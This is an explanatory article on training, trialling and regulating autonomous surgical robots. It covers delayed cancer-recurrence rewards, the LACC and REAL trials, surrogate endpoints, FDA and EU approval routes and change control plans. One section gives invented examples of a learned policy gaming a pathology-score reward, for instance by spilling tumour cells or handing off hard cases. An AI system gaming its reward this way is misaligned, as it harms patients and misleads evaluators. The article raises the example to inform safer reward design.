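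In patients, a recurrence can take years to appear because it grows from too few cells for a scan to detect. Recurrence is also uncommon after many cancer operations, and it depends on the tumour, the drugs and the patient's health as well as the surgery. A patient can therefore relapse after a perfect operation or stay well after a poor one.

### Learning from a result that arrives years later

Reinforcement learning needs a reward that shows which movements to repeat. At 30 steps a second, a two-hour operation contains 216,000 steps. Even a policy that carries out 20 steps at a time makes 10,800 decisions, and the result that matters is a single yes or no, years later, on whether the cancer returned. Engineers call the task of working out which decisions led to the result *credit assignment*.

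The simplest method gives every decision in an operation the same credit or blame for the outcome. Harmless decisions turn up equally often in good and bad operations, so over enough operations their credit and blame even out, while harmful decisions end up with more blame. This can take a very large number of operations. If one careless movement raises the risk of recurrence from 10% to 12%, the training program has to detect that difference among all the other causes of recurrence, which is as hard as detecting it in a clinical trial.

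Many training methods also discount late rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each decision that passes before they arrive. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, the first of 10,800 decisions would be credited with 0.99¹⁰⁸⁰⁰ of the final reward, which is practically zero. Setting γ to 1 keeps the reward at full size but does not show which decision led to it.

If a developer retrains a policy every month and counts recurrences after three years, the results will describe a version that is 36 updates old. Simulation can't avoid the delay either, because its developers would need to know which leftover cells grow into a new tumour.

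### How many patients a fair comparison takes

Suppose that a robot and a surgeon have true recurrence rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The number of patients that a trial needs in each group is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The usual value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. With z₂ at 0.84, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference.

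Telling a 10% recurrence rate from 12% takes about 3,800 patients in each group, and doctors must follow each patient for years. The sample-size formula multiplies 2.8², or 7.84, by the sum of the two groups' variances (0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956), then divides by the square of the difference between the rates, 0.0004. Because the formula divides by the squared difference, detecting small differences takes a very large number of patients.

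| Recurrence rates compared | Patients needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |

These figures assume that nobody drops out and that a computer assigns patients to the groups at random, so that apart from the operation, the groups differ only by chance.

### The LACC trial

Radical hysterectomy for early cervical cancer best shows why surgeons have to wait to see whether cancer returns. In this operation, a surgeon removes the womb, the cervix, the tissue around them and the upper vagina. By the 2010s many surgeons were doing it through small cuts, with or without a teleoperated robot. Patients lost less blood and went home sooner than after open surgery, and American and European guidelines accepted either approach. An analysis that combined 22 studies of past patients, 2,922 in all,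 found no significant difference in recurrence or survival between the two approaches.

In the Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial, 33 centres around the world randomly assigned women to keyhole or open surgery (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018, *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer*). To take part, a centre had to submit two unedited videos and its results from at least ten keyhole operations. Surgeons chose whether to use a robot, and did so in 15.6% of the keyhole operations.

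LACC was a *non-inferiority* trial, designed to show that keyhole surgery was not worse than open surgery by more than a set margin. The main measure was disease-free survival at 4.5 years, defined as the share of women with neither a recurrence nor a death from cervical cancer. The team expected 90% after open surgery and allowed keyhole surgery to fall short by up to 7.2 percentage points.

In June 2017 the independent safety committee noticed more deaths in the keyhole group and paused recruitment. By November, further data had confirmed the imbalance, and the committee closed the trial to new patients after 631 of the planned 740 had joined. *LACC Trial* (Ramirez, Robledo and colleagues, 2024) reports the final analysis, which covers the full 4.5 years of follow-up. The complication rates and hospital stays below come from the 2018 report and the survival rates from the final analysis.

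| | Keyhole surgery (319 women) | Open surgery (312 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Complications during the operation | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Complications in the next six weeks | 25.3% | 25.7% |
| Median hospital stay | 3 days | 5 days |
| Disease-free survival at 4.5 years | 85.0% | 96.0% |
| Overall survival at 4.5 years | 90.6% | 96.2% |

Keyhole surgery was as good or better on the early measures, but women's survival was clearly worse after it. Anyone who judged the operations after six weeks, or trained a robot on the six-week results, would have preferred keyhole surgery.

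The size of the harm was uncertain at first. The 2018 report estimated that women in the keyhole group were dying at six times the rate of the others, but this was based on only 22 deaths, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.8 to 20. The final estimate, based on 38 deaths, was 2.7. The estimate for recurrence changed little, from 3.7 to 3.9.

LACC provides weaker evidence about robotic surgery than about keyhole surgery in general, because only 45 women had a robotic operation. Their disease-free survival was 10.4 percentage points lower than the open-surgery group's, almost the same gap as for other keyhole surgery, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 24.7 points lower to 3.9 points higher.

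#### Why keyhole surgery might have been worse

The investigators could not identify the cause from the trial, but they listed several possibilities. During keyhole surgery, surgeons often move the womb with a *uterine manipulator*, a rod they insert through the cervix, and the rod may break tumour cells loose. Surgeons also fill the abdomen with carbon dioxide. If they cut through the vagina from inside the abdomen, the gas flows over the exposed tumour and may carry cells away.

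Some evidence supports the gas explanation. Ramirez and colleagues cite a study of 128 keyhole patients in which cancer returned in 16% of those whose surgeon cut the vagina from inside the abdomen, compared with 5% of those whose surgeon cut it from below. *Long-Term Oncological Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Open Radical Surgery*, a later comparison of past patients, reports that in experimental models carbon dioxide under pressure can help tumour cells implant in the lining of the abdomen. The sites where cancer returned in LACC also fit this explanation. After open surgery, 43% of recurrences were at the top of the vagina, where the surgeon had cut, compared with 15% after keyhole surgery. Every recurrence elsewhere in the pelvis was in the keyhole group.

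The evidence on the manipulator comes from comparisons of past patients. In SUCCOR, a European study that *Complications of total laparoscopic hysterectomy* summarises, patients who had keyhole surgery did about as well as those who had open surgery if the surgeon had avoided the manipulator or had prevented tumour cells from spreading while cutting the vagina. Surgeons who took these precautions may also have been more careful in other ways, so the study can't prove that the precautions were the reason.

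Another possible cause is inexperience, since ten operations are few. Salehi and Falconer (2025), in *Final survival analysis from the LACC trial defines the current standard*, point out that all the recurrences in the first report came from 14 of the 33 centres. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 34 recurrences fell at random across 33 centres of equal size, about 21 centres would have at least one. The number would be lower if some centres treated many more women than others, as they usually do.

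#### The trials that followed

Three further trials are comparing keyhole with open surgery for cervical cancer. Two of them, the Robot-assisted Approach to Cervical Cancer (RACC) trial and Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer (ROCC), use only robotic surgery for the keyhole group. Salehi and Falconer, who run RACC, set out the designs of all three trials beside LACC's.

| Trial | Region | Keyhole method | Planned number of women | Main outcome | Uterine manipulator |
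|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACC | Worldwide | With or without a robot | 740 | Disease-free survival at 4.5 years | Allowed |
| Chinese trial | China | With or without a robot | 1,158 | Disease-free survival at 5 years | Allowed |
| RACC | Europe | Robot only | 768 | Recurrence-free survival at 5 years | Not allowed |
| ROCC | North America | Robot only | 840 | Disease-free survival at 3 years | Not allowed |

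Salehi and Falconer accept that LACC sets the current standard, but they argue that 48 recurrences are too few to discard an established technique. However, 37 of the 48 were in the keyhole group, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 4,500 trials, so chance is not a good reason to doubt the result. Their better argument is that many centres moved from ordinary keyhole instruments to robots during the nine years of recruitment, so LACC's results may be for a technique that many surgeons no longer use. Both have an interest in the answer because they lead a robotic trial, and Falconer sits on the board of Surgical Science, which makes surgical simulators.

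The first RACC results appeared in October 2026, but they cover only complications and recovery. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026), 900 women took part. Complications during the operation, mostly minor, affected 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group. After 30 days the rates were nearly the same, at 33.4% and 34.8%. The recurrence results will come later. OCRA's *A Trial of Robotic Versus Open Hysterectomy Surgery in Cervix Cancer*, a register entry, gives August 2028 as the completion date for ROCC.

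Even good results from RACC and ROCC would leave the cause of the LACC result unclear. Both trials replace ordinary keyhole instruments with a robot and also ban the manipulator, so nobody could tell which change had helped. That may not matter to a hospital choosing an operation, but it would matter to someone writing a reward for a surgical policy, who needs to know which movements the policy should avoid.

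### The REAL trial

Robotic surgery has had better results in rectal cancer. In the REAL trial, 11 experienced Chinese centres assigned 1,240 patients with tumours in the middle or lower rectum to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery, and 1,171 were included in the analysis. Surgeons controlled the robots throughout. The main outcome was *locoregional recurrence*, the return of cancer in or near where it started, within three years.

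*Robotic vs Laparoscopic Surgery for Middle and Low Rectal Cancer* (2026), a summary from the European Society of Coloproctology, gives recurrence rates of 1.6% after robotic surgery and 4.0% after ordinary keyhole surgery. Disease-free survival was 87.2% in the robotic group and 83.4% in the keyhole group. Patients in the robotic group also had better bladder and sexual function in the months after surgery.

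The difference is about 9 recurrences against 23. By the formula above, a trial would need about 740 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. REAL had about 585 per group, which gives a chance of about 70%. Trials of that size tend to overestimate the effects they do detect, because chance often helps those results reach statistical significance. The confidence interval runs from a 78% reduction in the rate of recurrence to an 8% reduction.

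Overall survival was 94.7% with the robot and 93.0% without, a difference that could be chance. Confirming a gap that small would take about 3,100 patients per group. Silva-Vaz, Cruz and Tralhão (2026), in *Robotic surgery for rectal cancer in 2026*, nevertheless call the trial a landmark. They caution that all the centres were in China and treated many patients. They also stress that the trial in effect compared expert surgeons using each method, so it can't fully separate the surgeon's skill from the effect of the robot.

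A smaller Korean trial, with 295 patients, found no advantage for robotic surgery. STITCHES's *Robot matches laparoscopy for rectal cancer survival* (2026) reports that about 92% of patients were alive after five years with either method. This doesn't contradict REAL, because at REAL's recurrence rates a trial of that size would have, on average, about six local recurrences in one group and two in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

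Anatomy may explain why keyhole surgery did well against rectal cancer and badly against cervical cancer. A rectal tumour usually sits inside an envelope of fat, the *mesorectum*, which the surgeon tries to remove whole. Finer instruments make this easier deep in a narrow pelvis. Salehi and Falconer note that cervical cancer has no such enclosure, so cutting the cervix from the vagina can expose the tumour. A robot's success against one cancer therefore doesn't show that it will succeed against another, and each operation may need its own long trial.

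### Can the removed tissue stand in for the years of waiting?

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. After rectal cancer surgery, a pathologist can check within days how complete the fatty envelope around the rectum is and how close the tumour comes to the cut surface. The most important distance is the *circumferential margin*, the gap between the tumour and the cut surface around the sides of the removed tissue. Pathologists usually count it as clear if it is more than 1 millimetre.

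Two trials used such scores to compare keyhole with open surgery. ACOSOG Z6051 recruited 486 patients in the United States and Canada, and ALaCaRT recruited 475 in Australia and New Zealand. Both counted an operation as successful if the envelope was intact enough and the margins were clear. Neither trial showed that keyhole surgery was as good as open surgery by this score.

Many readers took the trials' failure to show that keyhole surgery was as good as open surgery as proof that it was worse, but such a failure does not show that the two methods differ. *Guidance on the Surgical Management of Rectal Cancer* reports this mistake in 28.2% of 71 articles that cited the trials. Early follow-up seemed to support a more optimistic view of keyhole surgery. *Disease-free Survival and Local Recurrence for Laparoscopic Resection Compared With Open Resection* (2019) reports local recurrence rates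 in the Z6051 trial of 4.6% after keyhole surgery and 4.5% after open surgery.

The two teams had planned from the start to pool their patients. *Laparoscopic versus open surgery for rectal cancer* (Brown, Stevenson and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined results for 935 patients, followed for a median of five years.

| | Keyhole | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Successful operation by tissue score | 85.1% | 89.9% |
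| Envelope complete or nearly complete | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Clear circumferential margin | 90.2% | 93.2% |
| Local recurrence within 3 years | 5.4% | 2.0% |
| Disease-free survival at 3 years | 75.2% | 76.5% |
| Overall survival at 5 years | 81.3% | 83.6% |

The tissue score correctly predicted which group would have more local recurrences. It is unclear whether it also predicted survival, because the survival differences are small and could be due to chance.

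Brown and colleagues then examined which parts of the score predicted survival. A clear circumferential margin was the only tissue measure that independently predicted both disease-free and overall survival. At any given time, the rate of recurrence or death among patients with a clear margin was about a third of the rate among those without one. The state of the envelope, where the two operations differed most clearly, did not predict survival once the margin was known. The operations differed by only three points on the margin, and that difference could have been due to chance.

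This helps explain why survival hardly differed. The reported ratio would put three-year disease-free survival at about 78% with a clear margin and 47% without one. If keyhole surgery leaves three more patients in every 100 without a clear margin, and each one's chance of disease-free survival falls by about 31 points, the rate for the whole group falls by about one point. A trial would need some 28,000 patients in each group to detect that difference, so a surrogate can be sound and still be impossible to confirm against survival in any feasible trial.

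The margin may also be a worse surrogate than this calculation assumes. Deep, advanced tumours are harder to cut around and more likely to return however well the surgeon cuts, so part of the link between margins and survival reflects the tumour rather than the surgery. Improving margins through better surgery would then improve survival less than the comparison between patients suggests. Brown and colleagues adjusted for some features of the tumour but could not adjust for all.

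Local recurrence is only a partial guide to survival. Radiotherapy for rectal cancer reduces local recurrence without clearly lengthening life, and Brown and colleagues think better surgery might do the same. Avoiding a recurrence in the pelvis still matters a great deal to patients, because such recurrences can be painful and hard to treat.

### How a robot could score well and serve patients badly

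A developer who can't wait three years for a reward will be tempted to use the pathologist's score instead. But the link between the score and survival comes from operations in which surgeons were trying to cure the patient. A policy trained on the score with reinforcement learning will adopt any movement that raises it, whether or not the movement helps the patient, so the link may no longer hold.

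An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that cancer returns in 5% of patients with a clear margin and 30% of those without. Policy A achieves a clear margin in 92% of operations, so its recurrence rate is 0.92 × 5% + 0.08 × 30% = 7.0%. Policy B has learned to pull the tumour hard to one side, which makes more room to cut and raises its rate of clear margins to 96%. By the same calculation, its recurrence rate should be 6.0%.

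But in one operation in ten, the pulling squeezes tumour cells into the abdomen, and cancer returns in 40% of those patients. The true recurrence rate for B is then 0.9 × 6.0% + 0.1 × 40% = 9.4%. B scores better even though its results are worse, and the pathologist can't see why because the spilled cells stay in the patient. The same kind of failure may have occurred in LACC, if its investigators are right about spilled cells.

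A policy could also get truly clear margins by cutting too wide and removing the nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. A reward based only on the removed tissue would not account for that damage. It would also score a margin of 1.1 millimetres the same as one of 5, since both count as clear, and a margin of 0.9 the same as a cut straight through the tumour. If the robot could hand difficult cases to a surgeon, it might raise its average score by handing over every patient with a deep tumour.

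Adding terms for nerve damage or for force on the tumour would block the tricks that developers have thought of. Developers can also train a policy on one set of measures and judge the finished policy on others, so that it has had no chance to exploit the measures that decide whether it advances. Imitation learning reduces the risk because a policy that copies surgeons is less likely to make movements that no surgeon would. But it also copies mistakes that surgeons do not know they are making, which before the LACC trial included using the keyhole technique for cervical cancer.

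### How much the surgeon matters

All this matters because surgical technique can affect whether cancer returns. The best evidence for this comes from prostate cancer, where the statistician Andrew Vickers and his colleagues linked patients' results to the number of operations their surgeon had already done.

Prostate cancer suits this kind of study because a blood test gives an early warning. The prostate makes a protein called PSA, so its level should be close to zero after a surgeon removes the gland. A later rise, which doctors call a *biochemical recurrence*, shows that some cancer cells remain. It too is a surrogate, since many men with a rising PSA die of something else.

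Vickers and his colleagues found that the five-year rate of biochemical recurrence after open surgery was 17.9% when the surgeon had done 10 earlier operations and 10.7% when the surgeon had done 250. *Analysis of the Learning Curve of Surgeons without Previous Experience in Laparoscopy*, which quotes these figures, calculates that one recurrence would be avoided for every 14 men treated by the more experienced surgeon. The rate improved little after about 250 operations.

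*Data and programming code from the studies on the learning curve* describes a separate analysis of men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. The most experienced surgeons cured nearly all of them. If almost every such patient is curable, a recurrence in this group is mainly the result of the surgery rather than the tumour's biology. A developer testing a robot could learn most per patient by starting with such a group, although the result might not hold for advanced tumours.

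Experience doesn't always carry over to new instruments. *The learning curves of major laparoscopic and robotic procedures in urology*, a systematic review, reports that when surgeons moved to keyhole prostate surgery, their patients' recurrence rate was 12.3 points higher if the surgeons had experience in open surgery. Habits from open surgery may have interfered, though the two groups of surgeons probably also differed in age and training.

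Margins were again an imperfect guide to recurrence. Surgeons with fewer than 50 operations left cancer at the cut edge in 36% of patients, compared with 11% for surgeons with more than 1,000. Yet the surgeons with the best margins did not reliably have the lowest recurrence rates. Among individual patients, men with cancer at the cut edge had roughly twice the rate of recurrence.

Counting operations is a crude measure of surgeons' skill, so some researchers have scored skill directly. John Birkmeyer and colleagues (2013) asked surgeons to rate videos of 20 colleagues performing weight-loss surgery in Michigan. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of those by the highest-rated quarter. Nathan Curtis and colleagues (2020) scored videos from ALaCaRT and another rectal cancer trial and found that the most skilled surgeons removed the fatty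 envelope around the rectum properly far more often than the least skilled. Brian Brajcich and colleagues (2021) found that colon cancer patients lived longer if their surgeon had scored higher on video. That study covered fewer than 20 surgeons, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the result.

These findings suggest that a better way to choose recordings for imitation learning is to prefer surgeons whose patients stay well. As with the trials, though, this requires many patients. Distinguishing a surgeon with a 17.9% recurrence rate from one with a 10.7% rate takes about 370 patients each, and by then a beginner would have become experienced. Developers will therefore mostly have to choose surgeons by experience and rated skill.

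### Predicting the outcome from video

If software could watch an operation and estimate the chance that the cancer will return, developers could use that estimate as a reward on the day of the operation. Estimating the chance of a cure after every step would also help with credit assignment, working out which movements affected the result. If the estimate fell from 90% to 84% while the robot was freeing one side of the tumour, developers would attribute the six-point drop to its movements during that time. Reinforcement learning already uses such estimates, given by a *value function*, when rewards arrive late.

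The best test cases so far come from robotic prostate surgery. Andrew Hung and colleagues (2019) combined the robot's motion data from 100 operations with patients' records to predict when each man would regain bladder control. Given two patients, the model correctly predicted who would recover first about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Runzhuo Ma and colleagues (2022) broke 80 operations into more than 34,000 gestures, such as a spread or a cut, and used them to predict which men would recover erections within a year. Given one man who recovered and one who didn't, the better of their two models rated the first as more likely to recover 77% of the time.

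Both studies predicted common outcomes that appear within about a year. Recurrence is harder to predict because it is rarer and takes longer to appear. A collection of 1,000 rectal operations with a 4% recurrence rate would contain only 40 recurrences, far too few for a network to learn which of thousands of movements led to them.

Models that predict recurrence have mostly used pathology and patient records instead of video. Silva-Vaz and colleagues describe one built on 1,039 robotic rectal operations in six European countries, with a local recurrence rate of 3.8%. It used the stage of the cancer, the margins, the completeness of the removal and complications after surgery. It was right 77.1% of the time, while a program that always answered "no recurrence" would have been right 96.2% of the time. By a fairer measure, 76% of the time it gave a higher risk to a patient whose cancer returned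 than to one whose cancer didn't.

Because recurrence is rare, such a prediction is also less useful for a single patient. A model that correctly classified 77% of patients with a recurrence and 77% of those without would flag about 25 in every 100, and only about three of those 25 would have a recurrence. Using its predictions as a reward would penalize a policy for many operations that had gone well.

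A video model can also learn to estimate the difficulty of the case rather than the quality of the surgery, because tumours that are hard to remove look different on screen and return more often. A policy trained on its estimates would then be rewarded for easy patients. The endoscope does not show cells that drift away in the gas, so a model could learn to detect them from video only if the movements that release them were visible. A policy trained against the model will also tend towards whatever raises the model's score, whether or not it improves the surgery, as it would with the pathologist's score.

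### What registries could add

Registries are databases in which hospitals record every patient with a disease or every operation of a given type. They can supply the thousands of patients that trials struggle to recruit. The 33 LACC centres took nine years to enrol 631 women, and at that pace a trial with 3,800 in each group would take more than a century to fill.

Registries can also reveal what smaller studies miss. *Survival after minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for early-stage cervical cancer* (Melamed, Margul and colleagues, 2018), published in the same journal and on the same day as the first LACC results, used American cancer databases. Among 2,461 women, 9.1% of those who had keyhole surgery died within four years, compared with 5.3% of those who had open surgery. Most of the keyhole operations were robotic, unlike in LACC. The study also found that survival across the country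 was steady until 2006, when keyhole surgery began to spread, and then declined slightly each year.

The weakness of registries is that doctors, not chance, decide which operation each patient has. Suppose two methods are equally good, and cancer returns in 5% of patients with small tumours and 20% of those with large ones. If surgeons choose the robot mostly for easier cases, so that 80% of its patients have small tumours compared with 50% of open-surgery patients, the recurrence rates will be 8% for the robot and 12.5% for open surgery. The robot will look much better although it makes no difference. Adding 100,000 more patients would not correct this error and would make people more confident in the wrong answer. Melamed and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could see, and their result is much more convincing because it agrees with a randomised trial.

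Registries also contain only what hospitals record. *Analysis of the temporal changes in management of early-stage cervical cancer*, a German review of ten years of treatment, reports that surgeons used a uterine manipulator in 21.5% of cases. The records didn't consistently include the type of manipulator or how surgeons had used it, so the researchers couldn't test whether those details affected recurrence. For robots, a useful registry would have to store the software version, instrument motion and video alongside the patient's later history, which Open-H-Embodiment appears to lack.

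A registry-based randomised trial combines the strengths of both methods. A computer assigns patients to treatments at random, and the follow-up data come from the registry, so the trial doesn't have to pay to collect them. Swedish cardiologists used this design in a study published in 2013, assigning 7,244 heart attack patients to have a clot sucked out of the artery or not. The same design could compare a robot with surgeons, as long as hospitals recorded recurrences reliably.

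A robot would be easier to measure this way than any surgeon. A surgeon who does 100 cancer operations a year needs 38 years to reach 3,800, and changes in that time. If 100 robots ran the same fixed policy and each operated four times a week, they would reach 3,800 in under ten weeks. That speed is also the main danger. Three-year recurrence rates for those first patients would arrive only after the robots had operated on about 62,000 more, all of whom would have been exposed to any hidden flaw in the policy like the one in keyhole surgery for cervical cancer. Accident reports would not reveal the flaw, because nothing would have gone visibly wrong. Developers could reduce the danger by using few robots and keeping the same policy until the first recurrence results were in.

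## How are surgical robots approved and watched once they operate on patients?

Regulators must decide whether a robot may operate on patients years before anyone can know the recurrence rate after its operations. They base that decision on the evidence available at the time, and after approval they rely on reports of what goes wrong.

### The American routes

A company can get a surgical robot onto the American market in three ways, and a separate permission covers studies of robots that aren't yet on sale.

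*510(k) clearance* is for devices similar to one already on the market, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may work differently if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and tests show that it is as safe and effective. One example is Moon Surgical's Maestro, whose software steers the camera in keyhole surgery (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026, *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons).

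*De Novo classification* is for a new kind of device with low to moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA writes safety rules for that kind, and later makers can cite the first device as their predicate. CMR Surgical's teleoperated Versius took this route.

*Premarket approval* is for the highest-risk devices. The maker has to show directly that the device is safe and effective, usually through clinical trials. Guzman and colleagues describe this route as rare for surgical tools that use AI. Their one example, which the FDA was still reviewing, is a scanner that looks for cancer at the cut edge during breast surgery.

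An *investigational device exemption* lets researchers use an unapproved device on patients in a study. If the device could seriously harm someone, both the FDA and the hospital's ethics board must approve the study. The FDA also has a programme for early feasibility studies, which usually start with fewer than ten patients while the maker is still changing the design.

| Route | Bench evidence | Animal evidence | Human evidence |
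|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with the predicate, plus software and electrical tests | Where bench tests leave a question open | Usually none |
| De Novo classification | Tests of each risk that the maker and the FDA identify | Common for surgical robots | Often a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | Full testing of the device and its manufacture | Usual, under formal laboratory standards | Clinical trials, almost always |
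| Permission for a human study | Enough to justify the risk to the first patients | Usual for a new surgical device | None needed, but the maker must report any earlier use |

The FDA route for a robot with a learned policy would depend mostly on its task. A robot that held the camera could probably get clearance. One that clipped and cut the cystic duct would have no obvious predicate, so it would need De Novo classification, or full approval if the FDA decided that no set of rules could control the risk. A robot doesn't need full approval just because it is autonomous. AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for prostate surgery, entered the market by the De Novo route in 2017.

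Guzman and colleagues propose stricter rules for any system that can start an irreversible action by itself, including trials in several phases and automatic shutdown triggers. However, their high-risk group also includes the Versius, which makes no decisions. They leave the key numbers blank, asking for trials of at least "X" procedures and reports within "X" hours of a critical incident.

The predicate system works badly for learned policies. Once one clipping robot was on the market, a competitor could claim that its own robot was equivalent. But two networks with the same design make different mistakes if they learned from different recordings, so a comparison on paper would reveal little. The FDA would have to see both robots attempt the same difficult cases. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University, explains in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating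 room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, that makers of AI devices commonly cite predicates that contain no AI. He adds that most of these devices reach the market without tests on patients.

### The European route

In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies, rather than a single agency, check a maker's evidence under the Medical Devices Regulation of 2017. National governments authorise these bodies. The maker must evaluate clinical data for every device, but for many it can use published data on an equivalent device. For devices in class III, the highest risk class, it must normally run a study on people. Class III includes treatment devices that make their own diagnosis and act on it, such as automatic defibrillators. A robot that identified the cystic duct and cut it without a surgeon's approval might fall under the same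 rule.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, explains that AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if it meets both of two conditions: the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and a notified body has to assess the device. A surgical policy would almost certainly qualify. Its maker would have to manage the quality of the training data, keep logs, and make sure people can oversee the system.

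The EU AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved their start date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Makers will have to satisfy both the Act and the medical device rules, although the European Commission may remove duties in the Act that duplicate those rules. According to Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, one combined assessment will cover both.

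A robot already on the market by August 2028 falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore avoid them by launching early and not changing the robot's control policy, which could discourage retraining that would make the robot safer.

The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the public health committee kept most of the proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026.

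### Updating a robot that keeps learning

A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety. A learned policy might change every month, so the FDA lets makers agree on changes in advance in a *predetermined change control plan*. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the maker can then make those changes without a new submission, whichever route the device took to market. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

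A plan has three parts. For a robot that clips the cystic duct, they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications:** the maker will retrain the policy on new recordings from the same model of robot, to improve its handling of inflamed gallbladders.
- **Modification protocol:** each new version must place 59 clips in a row correctly on perfused organs before release.
- **Impact assessment:** the maker sets out the benefits and risks of retraining and explains how the tests would catch a version that had got worse.

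Under this invented plan, a policy that misplaces 5% of its clips would pass only about one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048). But if the maker tested 12 such versions in a year, there would be a 45% chance that at least one passed. A policy that misplaces only 1% of its clips would fail almost half the time. A good plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts as well as set the pass mark.

Small losses can also add up. If each version may be two percentage points worse than the one before, the tenth update could be 20 points worse than the original without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents this.

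A maker can't use a change plan to make a supervised robot unsupervised, because that would change the robot's intended use. Change plans also suit a policy that stays fixed between releases better than one that learns continuously. If robots kept learning separately in each hospital, they would soon be running different policies, and no test result would apply to all of them. The AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a maker specifies at the first assessment.

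### Introducing a new operation in stages

Authorisation lets a company sell a robot, but surgeons still have to work out how to use it and for whom. The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009, divides this work into five stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study.

*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* explains why the way drugs are tested doesn't suit surgery. The result depends on the surgeon and the team, the technique keeps changing during early use, and surgeons and patients often prefer one operation too strongly to accept random assignment. A robot with a fixed policy would be a little more like a drug, because it would operate with the same skill in every hospital. Different people would still prepare the patient and handle problems, though.

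The table applies the framework to one task, holding the gallbladder up so that the surgeon can see the ducts. The purpose of each stage and the small numbers in the early stages follow *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery*, and the preclinical stage follows advice for AI robots that Guzman and colleagues summarise. The robot's details are invented.

| Stage | Purpose | Robot that holds up the gallbladder |
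|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preclinical testing | The team tests the software alone, then in a simulator, on perfused organs and in a few live pigs |
| 1, idea | Proof of concept | Fewer than ten carefully chosen patients; the surgeon approves each pull |
| 2a, development | Refining the technique | A few dozen chosen patients; the team records every change to the software and instruments |
| 2b, exploration | Learning how it works in wider use | Several hospitals, with inflamed gallbladders included; the surgeon watches and can take over, but no longer approves each pull |
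| 3, assessment | Comparison | A computer assigns patients at random to the robot or a human assistant |
| 4, long-term study | Surveillance | A registry records every operation, with the software version |

The surgeon is still watching at stage 4. Letting the robot hold the gallbladder unwatched would be a new procedure, and the safest course would be to start again at stage 1. The supervised results would help, but they don't show what the robot would have done if the surgeon hadn't taken over. If surgeons took over in 30 of 3,000 operations and no patient was harmed, the injury rate under supervision would be below about 0.1%. Without supervision it could be around 1%, if every takeover prevented an injury.

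Developers can collect some evidence earlier by running the policy silently, so that it receives the live images and proposes movements while a surgeon operates. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to AI, includes silent testing and warns that a system may have learned from millions of past observations without any evidence from live use. A silent test can show that a policy would have gripped the wrong structure, but not whether it would have corrected itself, because the next image reflects the surgeon's movement.

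*Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most platforms had published evidence only up to stage 2b of evaluation, and that only Intuitive's had been fully evaluated. It attributes this partly to competition, which encourages hospitals to adopt robots quickly. All of these robots need a surgeon at the controls, so evaluations of robots that act by themselves will have little earlier evidence to build on.

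### What early patients should know

Nobody knows how large the risk is for patients in stage 1. SRT-H succeeded on all eight gallbladders from dead pigs, but that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as 37%, and operating on live patients is harder. An honest doctor would tell patients that the risk is unknown instead of quoting eight out of eight.

In an American device study, researchers must tell patients about the foreseeable risks, the alternatives and their right to withdraw at any time. A patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw, so the doctor and patient should agree beforehand on when the surgeon will switch the robot off. Patients would also need to know which movements the robot makes autonomously, how many operations this version has performed, and whether the surgeon has a financial interest in the robot.

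Being the first patient to have a robotic procedure carries risks, even when a surgeon teleoperates the robot. In 2015 a man in Newcastle, England, died after the first robotic mitral valve repair in Britain. A coroner concluded in 2018 that he would probably have survived conventional surgery. Two experts who had come to guide the surgeon left before the operation ended.

It is hard to choose the first patients fairly. Someone who needs a routine gallbladder removal has little to gain from a surgical robot, because a surgeon can already do the operation safely. A robot could help someone with no surgeon nearby more, but that person is less free to refuse. A study limited to straightforward cases, with a surgeon at the table, avoids this pressure to accept, but it asks volunteers to take a risk mainly to benefit later patients.

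After authorisation, the special rules for research no longer apply. A hospital would use its ordinary consent form, and a patient might never learn that the maker had replaced the robot's control policy the week before under a change plan.

### Safeguards during the operation

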